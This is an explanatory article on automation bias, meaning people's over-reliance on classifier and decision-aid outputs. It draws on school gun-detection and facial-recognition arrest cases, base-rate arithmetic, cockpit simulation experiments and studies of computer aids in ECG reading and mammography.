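# Automation bias: how AI classifications override professional judgement

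## What is automation bias, and what does an AI classifier tell the person who decides?

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described the bias in aviation, where pilots share the work with systems that monitor the aircraft and recommend actions, and later documented it among doctors who use computer advice. Research on the bias now includes artificial intelligence because so many professions use classifiers. A classifier assigns a case to a category, such as suspicious or clear for a mammogram, high or low risk for a borrower, or permitted or forbidden for a post. In most of these jobs a person still makes the decision, at least formally.

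On 9 December 2025, the surveillance system at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, classified a clarinet in a student's hands as a gun. Trained employees at ZeroEyes, the company that runs the system, look at flagged images before the company alerts anyone, but they did not stop this alert. The school locked down, and an officer searched classrooms until he found the student in the band room with the clarinet, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

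It is hard to tell whether this was automation bias. According to the police report cited in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), the boy was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day and holding the instrument like a shouldered rifle. A co-founder of ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that the company had made no error and that sending police was better than not sending them. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the same newspaper that a reviewer who has only seconds to check a computer's gun alert will lean towards calling the object a weapon. Both accounts fit the facts. Choosing between them would require showing the same still to equally experienced people without the flag and counting how many called it a gun. That count would provide the unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of people decide the same cases without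 the machine. News stories almost never include one, so incidents like this can illustrate automation bias but can't measure it.

### What the term covers

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automation bias in cockpit simulations, defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. By this definition, the bias is a failure to seek and process information carefully, so a radiologist who copies the machine's answer without studying the image shows it even when the machine is right, though nobody notices it then.

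Later definitions put more emphasis on conflict between the machine's output and other evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe people who favour automated recommendations over their own judgement even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in the policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call it over-reliance on an automated system, and they see it as a threat to the user's meaningful control of that system. Over-reliance means giving the output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Under-reliance, the opposite failure, also causes deaths and financial losses, and the same person can make both errors within a few hours.

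Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five of these studies, Skitka says people make a commission error when they follow a machine's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine didn't detect it. Locking down a school because a classifier mistook a clarinet for a rifle would be a commission error, and missing a real rifle because no alert came would be an omission error. Skitka's definition of commission errors covers both people who never looked at the other evidence and people who looked and discounted it, and a remedy that works for one group may do nothing for the other.

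Automation complacency is a related problem in which people monitor an automated system too little, so they notice its failures late or not at all. Researchers disagree about how distinct it is from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention at the centre of both, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an experiment that measures one does not necessarily measure the other. Complacency concerns how someone watches a system over hours or months, while automation bias concerns what someone does with a particular output.

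### From a case to a score to a category

Developers usually build a classifier from a large set of examples that people have already labelled, such as images of people with and without guns. Training adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until it gives high values for one category and low values for the other. When a new case arrives, the system turns it into numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say, or a borrower's income and missed payments) and runs them through the function to get a score. If the score is above a threshold that someone, perhaps the vendor or the customer, has chosen, the system puts the case in the first category.

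If the threshold is 0.70, cases that score 0.71 and 0.99 both reach the reviewer as "suspicious", while cases that score 0.69 and 0.02 are both "clear". A reviewer who sees only the category doesn't know how far the score was from the threshold, which is the best available clue to which cases deserve a second look. The reviewer also can't tell how cautious the threshold is. The ZeroEyes co-founder said that school officials and police chiefs want the alert even where there is only "a fraction of a doubt", which amounts to asking for a low threshold. That may be sensible, but a "gun" alert is weaker evidence under a low threshold than under a high one, and the person who receives it ought to know which is in force.

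The person who decides may also not know what the classification was based on. In 2025 police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant in a bank fraud case for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who said she had never been to the state. The neighbouring West Fargo department had run the photo on a fake ID through facial recognition software, which returned her as a potential suspect. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos, their police chief said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). That mattered because the face on a fake ID may not be that of the person who carries it. West Fargo had the same match but charged nobody, saying it lacked the evidence. The two departments differed in what they took the match to mean, though Fargo police also say they took investigative steps independent of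 the AI.

Showing the score doesn't automatically solve this, because people misread scores. Facial recognition software used by investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man who had sold a stolen car. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The sheriff's office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor.

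The score in an "85 percent match" measures how alike two faces are under one system's method, not how likely they are to belong to the same person. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* points out that likeness does not establish identity, let alone guilt. The probability that the match is the culprit depends on how many other people would have scored as high, and on whether the culprit is in the database at all. The Jacksonville office can search about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photos, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If one innocent face in a million scored 85 or more (an invented rate, for illustration), a search of 40 million photos would turn up about 40 innocent people.

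### Why most flags can be wrong when the classifier is good

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Vendors and researchers like to quote these two because they depend little on how common the condition is. A person looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases and depends heavily on how common the condition is.

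If 60 of 10,000 screening mammograms show cancer, a classifier with 85% sensitivity and 92% specificity flags 51 of those 60 (85%). It also flags about 795 of the 9,940 mammograms without cancer (8%).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 51 | 795 | 846 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 9,145 | 9,154 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 51 divided by 846, or about 6%. Across all the mammograms the classifier puts some 92% of women in the right category, and yet 94% of its flags are false alarms. In general, with *p* for the share of cases that have the condition:

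positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In a clinic where 3,000 of 10,000 patients have cancer, the same classifier's positive predictive value rises to 82%, with no change to the software. If the threshold is lowered in screening, so that sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity drops to 80%, the classifier catches 57 of the 60 cancers but also raises 1,988 false alarms. Fewer than 3% of its flags are then correct.

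The flag is still useful. Before the classifier ran, a woman's chance of having cancer was 0.6%; a flag raises it to about 6%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. A radiologist therefore makes a serious mistake either by obeying every flag or by learning from the false alarms to ignore them. The right response is to look harder at the flagged images and then decide based on what they show, a step that automation bias removes.

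The choice of denominator can make an error rate look better or worse than it should. Police in Western Australia reported scanning more than 905,000 faces in a live facial recognition trial, which produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. Their published error rate, as quoted by Eurasia Review, was 0.0009% of faces scanned. For an officer responding to an alert, the error rate is eight in 209, or nearly 4%, which is still a good record but about four thousand times the published rate. ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Without a count of false alerts for the same period, a reviewer can't use that figure to judge how much to trust the next alert.

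### Where the classifier sits in the work

The same classifier can invite different errors depending on when its output reaches the person.

The classifier's output usually appears alongside the case. When a radiologist opens an image, for example, the suggested category is already there. This invites commission errors, because the radiologist never forms an independent view, and omission errors, because an image with no mark looks already cleared. Computer readings of heart tracings are presented the same way. Thulesius, Lindow and colleagues found in *Erroneous computer-based ECG interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* that doctors in Swedish primary care left 36 of 89 wrong readings of these two rhythm disorders uncorrected.

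Alternatively, the person decides first and sees the output afterwards. The distinctive risk is negative consultation, which means changing a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the output. This arrangement leaves a record of the person's first judgement, so an employer or researcher can count the changes for better and for worse. But it may tempt people to read less carefully the first time because they expect the software to catch whatever they miss.

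The number of flags can also be a problem. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a study at two hospitals, software compared 25,104 X-rays with the reports that radiologists had already signed and flagged 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist judged that 47 of them contained clinically relevant missed findings, and the hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35. Those 35 included 25 lung nodules and six collapsed lungs, which were well worth finding, but there was only one confirmed miss for roughly every 150 flags. Without the outside radiologist, hospital staff would have had to review every flag themselves. People who do that for long tend to start dismissing flags by habit, which safety specialists call alarm fatigue.

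A classifier can also sort the cases before anyone sees them. ZeroEyes, for example, scans live video and sends only the suspected guns to its reviewers. The typical failure is an omission error that reviewers can't correct, because they never see the missed case. In January 2025 a 17-year-old killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had a different company's gun detection software. The shooter was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon, so it raised no alert. In the mammogram example, a hospital that had radiologists read only the flagged images would cut their reading by more than 90%, but nine cancers would be in images they never read. Reviewers of the flagged cases still face the pull towards commission errors that Marlow described, because they know that the classifier has already flagged everything in their queue.

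Finally, the classifier can decide alone unless somebody challenges the result. For example, a platform removes a post automatically, and a moderator looks at it only if the poster appeals. Challenges correct the two kinds of error unevenly. Someone whose post was removed has a reason to complain, but nobody appeals when a fraudulent application is approved, so a review process that depends on complaints will find false alarms and very few misses. The moderator who reviews an appeal is also answering a slightly different question, whether there is good enough reason to reverse an existing decision.

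An organisation may believe that it has one of these arrangements while operating another. Facial recognition in Fargo was supposed to provide a lead for detectives to investigate alongside other evidence. Lipps spent more than five months in custody, and what undid the case was her defence lawyer's discovery of bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. In effect the match stood until the accused disproved it. (Fargo police say that they can't tell whether a probation matter or a fight over extradition accounts for part of the delay.)

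### Automation bias and algorithmic bias

Algorithmic bias means unfair errors in the system itself, such as a classifier being wrong more often about one ethnic group than another, while automation bias is a fault in how people use the output. Automation bias can occur even when the classifier is perfectly fair, and an unfair classifier can do harm even when no person is involved in the decision. The two problems become linked because institutions so often offer human review as the safeguard against unfair software.

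In January police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary 100 miles away, after facial recognition matched him to footage of the suspect. Choudhury said the suspect looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. According to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*, the police force defended the arrest by saying that officers had made a visual assessment after the match. That human check did not catch the error. Eastern Eye also reported that research for the Home Office found a false positive rate of 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces.

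Visual checks of this kind are weaker than they appear because the software has already selected for resemblance. In a lawsuit over another Florida arrest, quoted by Reason, the ACLU argues that a false match will by design look like the real perpetrator, and that putting that person's photo in a line-up "predictably taints any witness identification that follows". Police choose the other photos for their likeness to the candidate rather than to the culprit. In Richardson's case, a photo line-up was the only other investigative technique that Reason could identify. An alibi or a bank record is a better test because it does not depend on the algorithm.

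If officers check matches equally carefully for every group, they reduce the errors but not the relative disparity between groups. At the Home Office's rates, 10,000 searches for each group that should match nobody would produce 400 false matches for Asian faces and four for white faces. Officers who treat a match as settled catch none of these errors. If they caught 90% in each group, 40 and 0.4 would remain, still a ratio of a hundred to one. They would have to catch 99% of the false matches for Asian faces to reduce them to four, the number for white faces before any checking.

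## How was automation bias first shown in pilots?

In February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust by turning the control wheel further and further, which kept the aircraft roughly level while the crew worked on the engine. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed his failure to monitor the flight instruments and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

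Ten years later the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, and the receiver had switched to estimating the position from speed and heading, without allowing for wind or current. For more than a day the officers saw the ship's symbol on its planned route and did not check the position against the separate radio navigation receiver on the bridge.

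The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate work because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not automate and add the task of watching the machine. Research on vigilance had already found that even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills that they no longer practise but need when the machine fails. And if an organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge when the computer is wrong.

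Accident reports, like news stories about false alerts, can't establish whether automation causes such lapses, because they don't show how often people make them without it. Investigators also don't count the flights on which crews trusted the autopilot just as much and landed safely. There are usually other possible explanations too. The crew of flight 006 may have been tired, as they were about ten hours into their journey, and the Royal Majesty's crew may have missed their receiver's change of mode because it signalled the change with a brief chirp and a few small letters on a screen.

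Investigators also have to guess what people were thinking. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, quotes an account of an Airbus A320 that flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the control unit was in a mode where the same setting, "–33", meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. They may have trusted the automation too much to check it, or checked and misread the display. Both died, so nobody could ask them. An experimenter can give the same failure to many people and vary the automation.

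### Watching a machine that seldom changes

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published one of the earliest such experiments in 1993. Forty people in two experiments used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main version, they had to keep a target centred and manage the fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

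Participants detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. In the constant group, some people had a consistently good system and others a consistently mediocre one, so high reliability alone doesn't explain why they missed so many failures. Constant reliability itself seems to have made them check less. When Parasuraman and his colleagues removed the other two tasks and left only the gauges, participants detected nearly all the failures.

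That last result shows that participants could read the gauges and that the failures were visible. With three tasks to do, they focused on the ones no machine was helping with, which is known as automation complacency. The experiment is weaker evidence of what people do when a machine gives them an explicit wrong instruction. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California were testing that at about the same time.

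### Shutting down an engine

Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones in an airliner simulator at Ames. One electronic version required the crew to confirm each completed item. The other sensed the state of the aircraft and marked completed items automatically. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, then reported how crews using the three checklists handled an engine emergency in which the warnings pointed to one engine but the ordinary engine readings showed that the other was more badly damaged.

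Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 75% of crews with the self-marking checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper one. The gap is large, but it probably rests on very few crews. Degani and Palmer's simulation had twelve, all from one airline. If the percentages come from that simulation, as seems likely, and the experimenters divided the crews evenly among the checklists, the figures represent three crews out of four and one crew out of four. If four of those eight crews would have shut down the engine whichever checklist they had, assigning the eight at random would still produce a gap at least that wide, in the same direction, about a quarter of the time.

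Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory. They concluded that relying on memory discouraged crews from gathering information, much as the more automatic checklist did. Part of the problem may therefore come from any procedure, computerized or not, that lets a crew act without looking at the engine readings.

In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested professional pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which some automated functions failed without announcement. They missed 55% of these failures. The central alerting system also gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, and none of them did. Every pilot shut the engine down, though Aviation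 Today reports that "virtually all" of them did.

On a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own account, then, shutting it down was not the cautious choice, even though ignoring a real fire is far riskier than losing a healthy engine. Some also remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. The false fire is therefore good evidence that experts who knew the right procedure still made commission errors. The 55% is harder to interpret, because pilots miss things in manual flight too and no group flew the same route without the automation.

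### The experiment with an unaided group

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) provided that baseline. They had 80 undergraduates do the same simulated flight task, half with a computer aid and half without. Skitka's report to NASA describes the experiment in detail.

The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of the effort. In another, a marker crossed a map, and the student had to press one button as it passed a red triangle and another as it passed a blue triangle. A third part showed gauges whose needles sometimes moved into a red zone. When one did, the student had ten seconds to press the right button before the needle returned to normal. In the aided group, the fourth part showed messages identifying these events and the button to press.

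Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. For the aided group, the computer gave a correct instruction at 88 events, no instruction at six and a wrong instruction at six. The experimenters told these students that the computer could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so a student who saw a conflict between them and the computer had no reason to follow the computer.

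Of the six events where the aid was silent, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students missed 0.18, so the aided group caught 59% and the unaided group 97% of the same events. (The discussion in the NASA report gives 65% for the aided group, but the report's own average works out at 59%, which matches the journal article.) Pressing any button counted as noticing the event, and this generous scoring may be one reason the unaided students did so much better here than on the 88 ordinary events, of which they got 82% right.

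The aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. There is no equivalent rate for the unaided students, who had no instructions to follow. But the aided students knew that the instruments were right, so the result is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of two uncertain sources. They also believed the aid was fallible, estimating its reliability at about 82% on average when it was really 94%.

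And yet the aided group did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and the unaided group to 83.68. It is possible to reconstruct how the gains and losses add up:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct instruction | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 where the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
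| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The 6.00 is an inference from the totals, which add up only if the unaided students got full marks on the events where nobody told them to do the wrong thing. (The remaining difference of 0.01 in that column is rounding.)

The journal article's abstract stresses that people without automation outperformed people with it. This was true for the events at which the aid was silent, but the aided group was more accurate over the whole session. Aviation Today reported both of the aided group's error rates but not their higher overall accuracy. Someone who knew only the error rates might conclude that the aid should be removed, but removing it would have lost the students about eleven correct responses and regained about six.

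Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the aid fails. On these figures, the aid raised the rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points at events where it was right and lowered it by about 52 points at events where it failed, averaging the two kinds of failure. The overall gain would disappear if the aid failed at about 20% of events instead of 12%, assuming people relied on it as much as before. The calculation also counts every event equally, so an aid that raised the average score could still make flying more dangerous if the missed events were engine fires and the extra correct responses were routine radio calls.

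Although the aid helped with the buttons, the students who had it were no better than the unaided group at keeping the symbol on its target, and they rated the session as equally hard.

### Advice about ice

In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested a form of automated advice that more closely resembles a modern classifier. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both make it stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the problem worse. They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine pilots had no decision aid, and the other 18 received advice that was sometimes wrong. Nine of those 18 had a status display that reported where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond.

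Pilots stalled in 30% of encounters without the aid, 18% with accurate advice and 89% with inaccurate advice. Accurate advice lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points, while inaccurate advice raised it by 59. At these rates, the aid prevents more stalls than it causes only if it is wrong less than about 17% of the time. That is close to the break-even point for Skitka's students, though the tasks have little in common.

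The harm is clear, but it is less clear how much of it was due to automation bias. A pilot can't easily see ice on the tail and has little time to work out where it is from how the aircraft handles, so following the aid may have been the best decision available, even when it ended in a stall. Skitka's students had a reliable gauge on the same screen, so their errors are better evidence that people neglect information they could have used.

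Sarter and Schroeder also found that wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports, and they recommended status displays for any aid that is not perfectly reliable. The recommendation may appeal to designers of classifiers, who can choose between a status such as "probable tumour" and a command such as "recall this patient". However, a follow-up experiment on icing did not reproduce the difference between the two displays, and the original result was not very secure because each group had only nine pilots.

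### What carries over to classifiers

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that automation bias exists, because different teams found it with different tasks and Skitka's experiment compared identical events with and without an aid. They are much weaker evidence of how often a radiologist or a loan officer will make such errors.

The use of students is a smaller limitation than it may seem, because professional pilots made similar errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The professionals in the 1998 study also missed more than half of the silent failures and obeyed the false fire alert. These results don't suggest that expertise protects people from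 automation bias, although students working for course credit can't show how a professional behaves when lives or a licence are at stake.

A more serious difficulty is that the aid failed much more often than a real one would. An experimenter who has each person for only one afternoon must make the aid fail many times to measure anything, but a cockpit warning system that failed at 12 events in every 100 would not stay in service. People adjust to the failure rate they experience. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with a traffic warning and flew better as its false alerts became more frequent. Someone who works for years with an aid that hardly ever fails may therefore check less than Skitka's students did and miss a larger share of its failures, though there would be far fewer of them.

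Many classifiers raise flags that are correct far less often than these aids' instructions. Skitka's aid gave 94 instructions and 88 were correct, so an instruction had a positive predictive value of about 94%. In the mammogram example the figure was 6%, and we shouldn't expect a radiologist who sees mostly false flags to follow 65% of them. But nearly all of the unflagged images really were clear, so experience would teach her to trust the absence of a flag, which was also reliable on most occasions in the simulator. The cockpit findings about omission errors therefore probably apply better to screening than the findings about commission errors do.

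The quality of the other evidence also differs. Mosier argues that modern cockpit instruments have had nearly all the uncertainty engineered out of them, so a pilot who finds two displays in conflict knows that something is wrong. A shadow on an X-ray or a sarcastic post is more ambiguous. A professional who gives up her own reading of an ambiguous case because a classifier disagrees may be making a mistake, or she may be learning from a source that is right more often than she is. Researchers studying other professions therefore need an independent standard of the right answer, as well as an unaided baseline, before they can call deference a bias.

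Finally, most of the cockpit tasks required continuous monitoring. Skitka's students missed ten-second events while looking at another part of the screen. A loan application, by contrast, stays on the desk until someone decides it, and a radiologist reading a scan has the relevant image in front of her. Parasuraman's participants detected failures almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do, which suggests that a person with one case and enough time might catch many of a classifier's errors. But content moderators and busy radiologists often have other cases waiting and too little time, and checking a classifier's answer takes time from work they must do without one.

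## What did computer aids do to doctors' decisions before modern AI?

Computers were interpreting patients' test results for doctors long before modern AI. The *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* dates the first attempt to have a computer interpret an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to 1960. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) announced that its researchers had found computer readings of heart rhythm often inaccurate. By then, such readings were a standard feature of most ECG machines, and Americans were having an estimated 100 million ECGs a year. The ECG programs mostly applied rules that experts had written, such as limits on the time between two waves. Other aids looked for suspicious patterns on X-rays, warned about prescriptions or searched the medical literature.

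Doctors using these aids can usually inspect the evidence behind the output, but people can notice a conflict and still accept the machine's answer. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a drug-dispensing cabinet that displayed diltiazem, a heart drug, for a patient whose written record specified Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The nurse noticed the discrepancy but accepted the display, and the patient received the wrong drug. Staff caught the error only the next morning, when the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

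### Wrong readings of heart tracings

In 2003 Tsai and colleagues had 30 doctors interpret ECGs with or without the computer's reading. When the computer had misread the ECG, doctors who saw its reading got 93 of 180 answers wrong (52%), compared with 78 of 180 (43%) for doctors who didn't see it, according to Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Doctors also agreed with the computer's specific mistake more often when they had seen it.

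The second figure, the unaided baseline, shows that doctors often misread these tracings even without a computer reading. Without this baseline, automation bias might have seemed responsible for all 93 errors, but the comparison suggests that it explains about 15, and even that difference could be due to chance. However, the review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* counts Tsai's experiment among those in which computer readings made diagnosis more accurate. As in the cockpit experiments, an aid can help overall and still do harm in the cases it gets wrong.

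A wrong computer reading can also change the treatment doctors recommend. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 hospital residents a short case description and an ECG and asked them to interpret the ECG and choose what to do. Of the 56 who saw an erroneous computer reading, 17 recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Five of the 49 without the reading recommended it.

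Goddard pooled these two experiments with two others. In 1995, Hillson and colleagues tested computer reports on ECGs, and in 2006, Sowan and colleagues tested whether nurses noticed errors in orders for children's drug infusions. The table shows how often participants made a wrong decision when they had incorrect computer output, compared with participants who didn't have that output.

| Experiment | Wrong with the computer's output | Wrong without it |
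|---|---|---|
| Hillson, ECGs | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai, ECGs | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Southern, ECGs | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Sowan, drug orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This is a relative increase, not the rate at which doctors followed wrong advice. In absolute terms, the error rate rose by about 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%.

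All four experiments found effects in the same direction, which is reassuring, but the interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every answer as independent. Tsai's 360 answers came from only 30 doctors, and each resident seems to be counted twice in Southern and Arnsten's totals, which are exactly double the number of residents in each group. Sowan's experiment is also less comparable with the others, because it compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones and so tested the effect of the orders' format more than the effect of a computer's judgement.

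The four experiments were a small part of the search in *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), which retrieved 13,821 papers from several fields and found 74 that met its criteria. Most of the research showed better overall performance with decision aids, but few studies had set out to measure what happened when the advice was wrong.

Records from ordinary practice show that these errors affect patients. In the Swedish primary care study by Lindow and colleagues, doctors left 36 of the software's 89 wrong readings uncorrected, and 12 patients received inappropriate anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. The records can't show how many of the 36 errors the doctors would have made without the software. A doctor who accepted every positive reading would have been right 91% of the time.

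Most clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said they did not trust current ECG software, and some had learned in training to ignore it. But a doctor who distrusts the software in general can still be swayed by its reading of a difficult tracing.

### Answers that went from right to wrong

Another group of experiments recorded each clinician's answer before and after using a computer, so the researchers could count negative consultations directly. In 2005 Westbrook and colleagues gave 75 Australian clinicians eight clinical questions and an online search system. One question was whether current evidence supported putting drainage tubes in the ears of a child with normal hearing (it did not). *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design* reports that the participants were 44 doctors and 31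 specialist nurses with an average of 17 years' experience, and that they had 80 minutes for all eight questions.

Goddard reports that the clinicians answered 29% of the questions correctly before searching and 50% afterwards. But 7% of answers went from right to wrong, which was about a quarter of those that had been right at first. Four times as many went from wrong to right.

McKibbon and Fridsma found almost no net benefit from electronic searches in 2006. Their 23 clinicians answered 46 questions using electronic sources they chose, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The number of correct answers rose from 18 to 19, according to *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*. Goddard puts the share that went from right to wrong at 11%, or about five answers, so about six must have gone from wrong to right to produce the net gain of one.

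Neither experiment had a control group that looked up the same questions in textbooks, asked a colleague or thought for another ten minutes. People change correct answers after any of these, especially if the first answer was partly a guess, so the 7% and 11% include changes that had nothing to do with automation. A search engine also doesn't give a verdict, so a clinician who misunderstands a relevant paper has made a mistake while examining evidence, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

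Goddard found similar rates for programs that suggested diagnoses, which are closer to a classifier. Friedman's 1999 study recorded negative consultations in 6% of cases and improvements in 12%, and Berner's 2003 study recorded negative consultations in 21 of 272 cases (8%). Goddard calls negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias because they exclude people who were wrong from the start. But without a control group, we can't tell whether the program changed people's minds or they would have changed them anyway.

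*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) compared prescribing with and without computer alerts in three sets of scenarios. Incorrect decision support increased omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, and participants made commission errors 52% to 66% of the time. Neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed the size of the effect.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

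The most detailed evidence from this period concerns computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography, where software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain signs of cancer. Its designers meant the marks to stop readers from overlooking suspicious areas, and left readers to judge whether those areas looked malignant. These studies used R2 ImageChecker, an early image-processing product that long predates the deep-learning systems radiologists use now. It had detected about 90% of cancers in earlier evaluations, but it placed an average of two marks per case, so most marks were false alarms.

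In a British trial, Taylor and colleagues had 50 film readers assess 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the software's marks and once without. They found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity. The software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show what readers did when it failed. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a set of 30 cancers and 30 normal cases on which the software failed much more often. It had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong area on 11 and left 9 unmarked.

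Twenty readers from the trial assessed these cases with the marks. They were told to study the films in the usual way before looking at the software's output. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. Because this rate was so low, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to assess the same films without the marks, and this group recalled 68%.

| Correct decisions | With the marks | Without the marks |
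|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

Unmarked films probably reassured readers, who then missed cancers they would otherwise have recalled. Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see on a mammogram, but even with the six most doubtful ones removed, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

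But the readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with the marks recalled fewer women in every row of the table. They recalled fewer even of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, although that difference was not statistically significant. Missing marks can't explain that difference, but the readers with the marks may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If so, part of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers has nothing to do with the software, though that gap was much wider than the nine-point gap for correctly marked cancers. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation, since 12 of the 20 readers with the marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without them.

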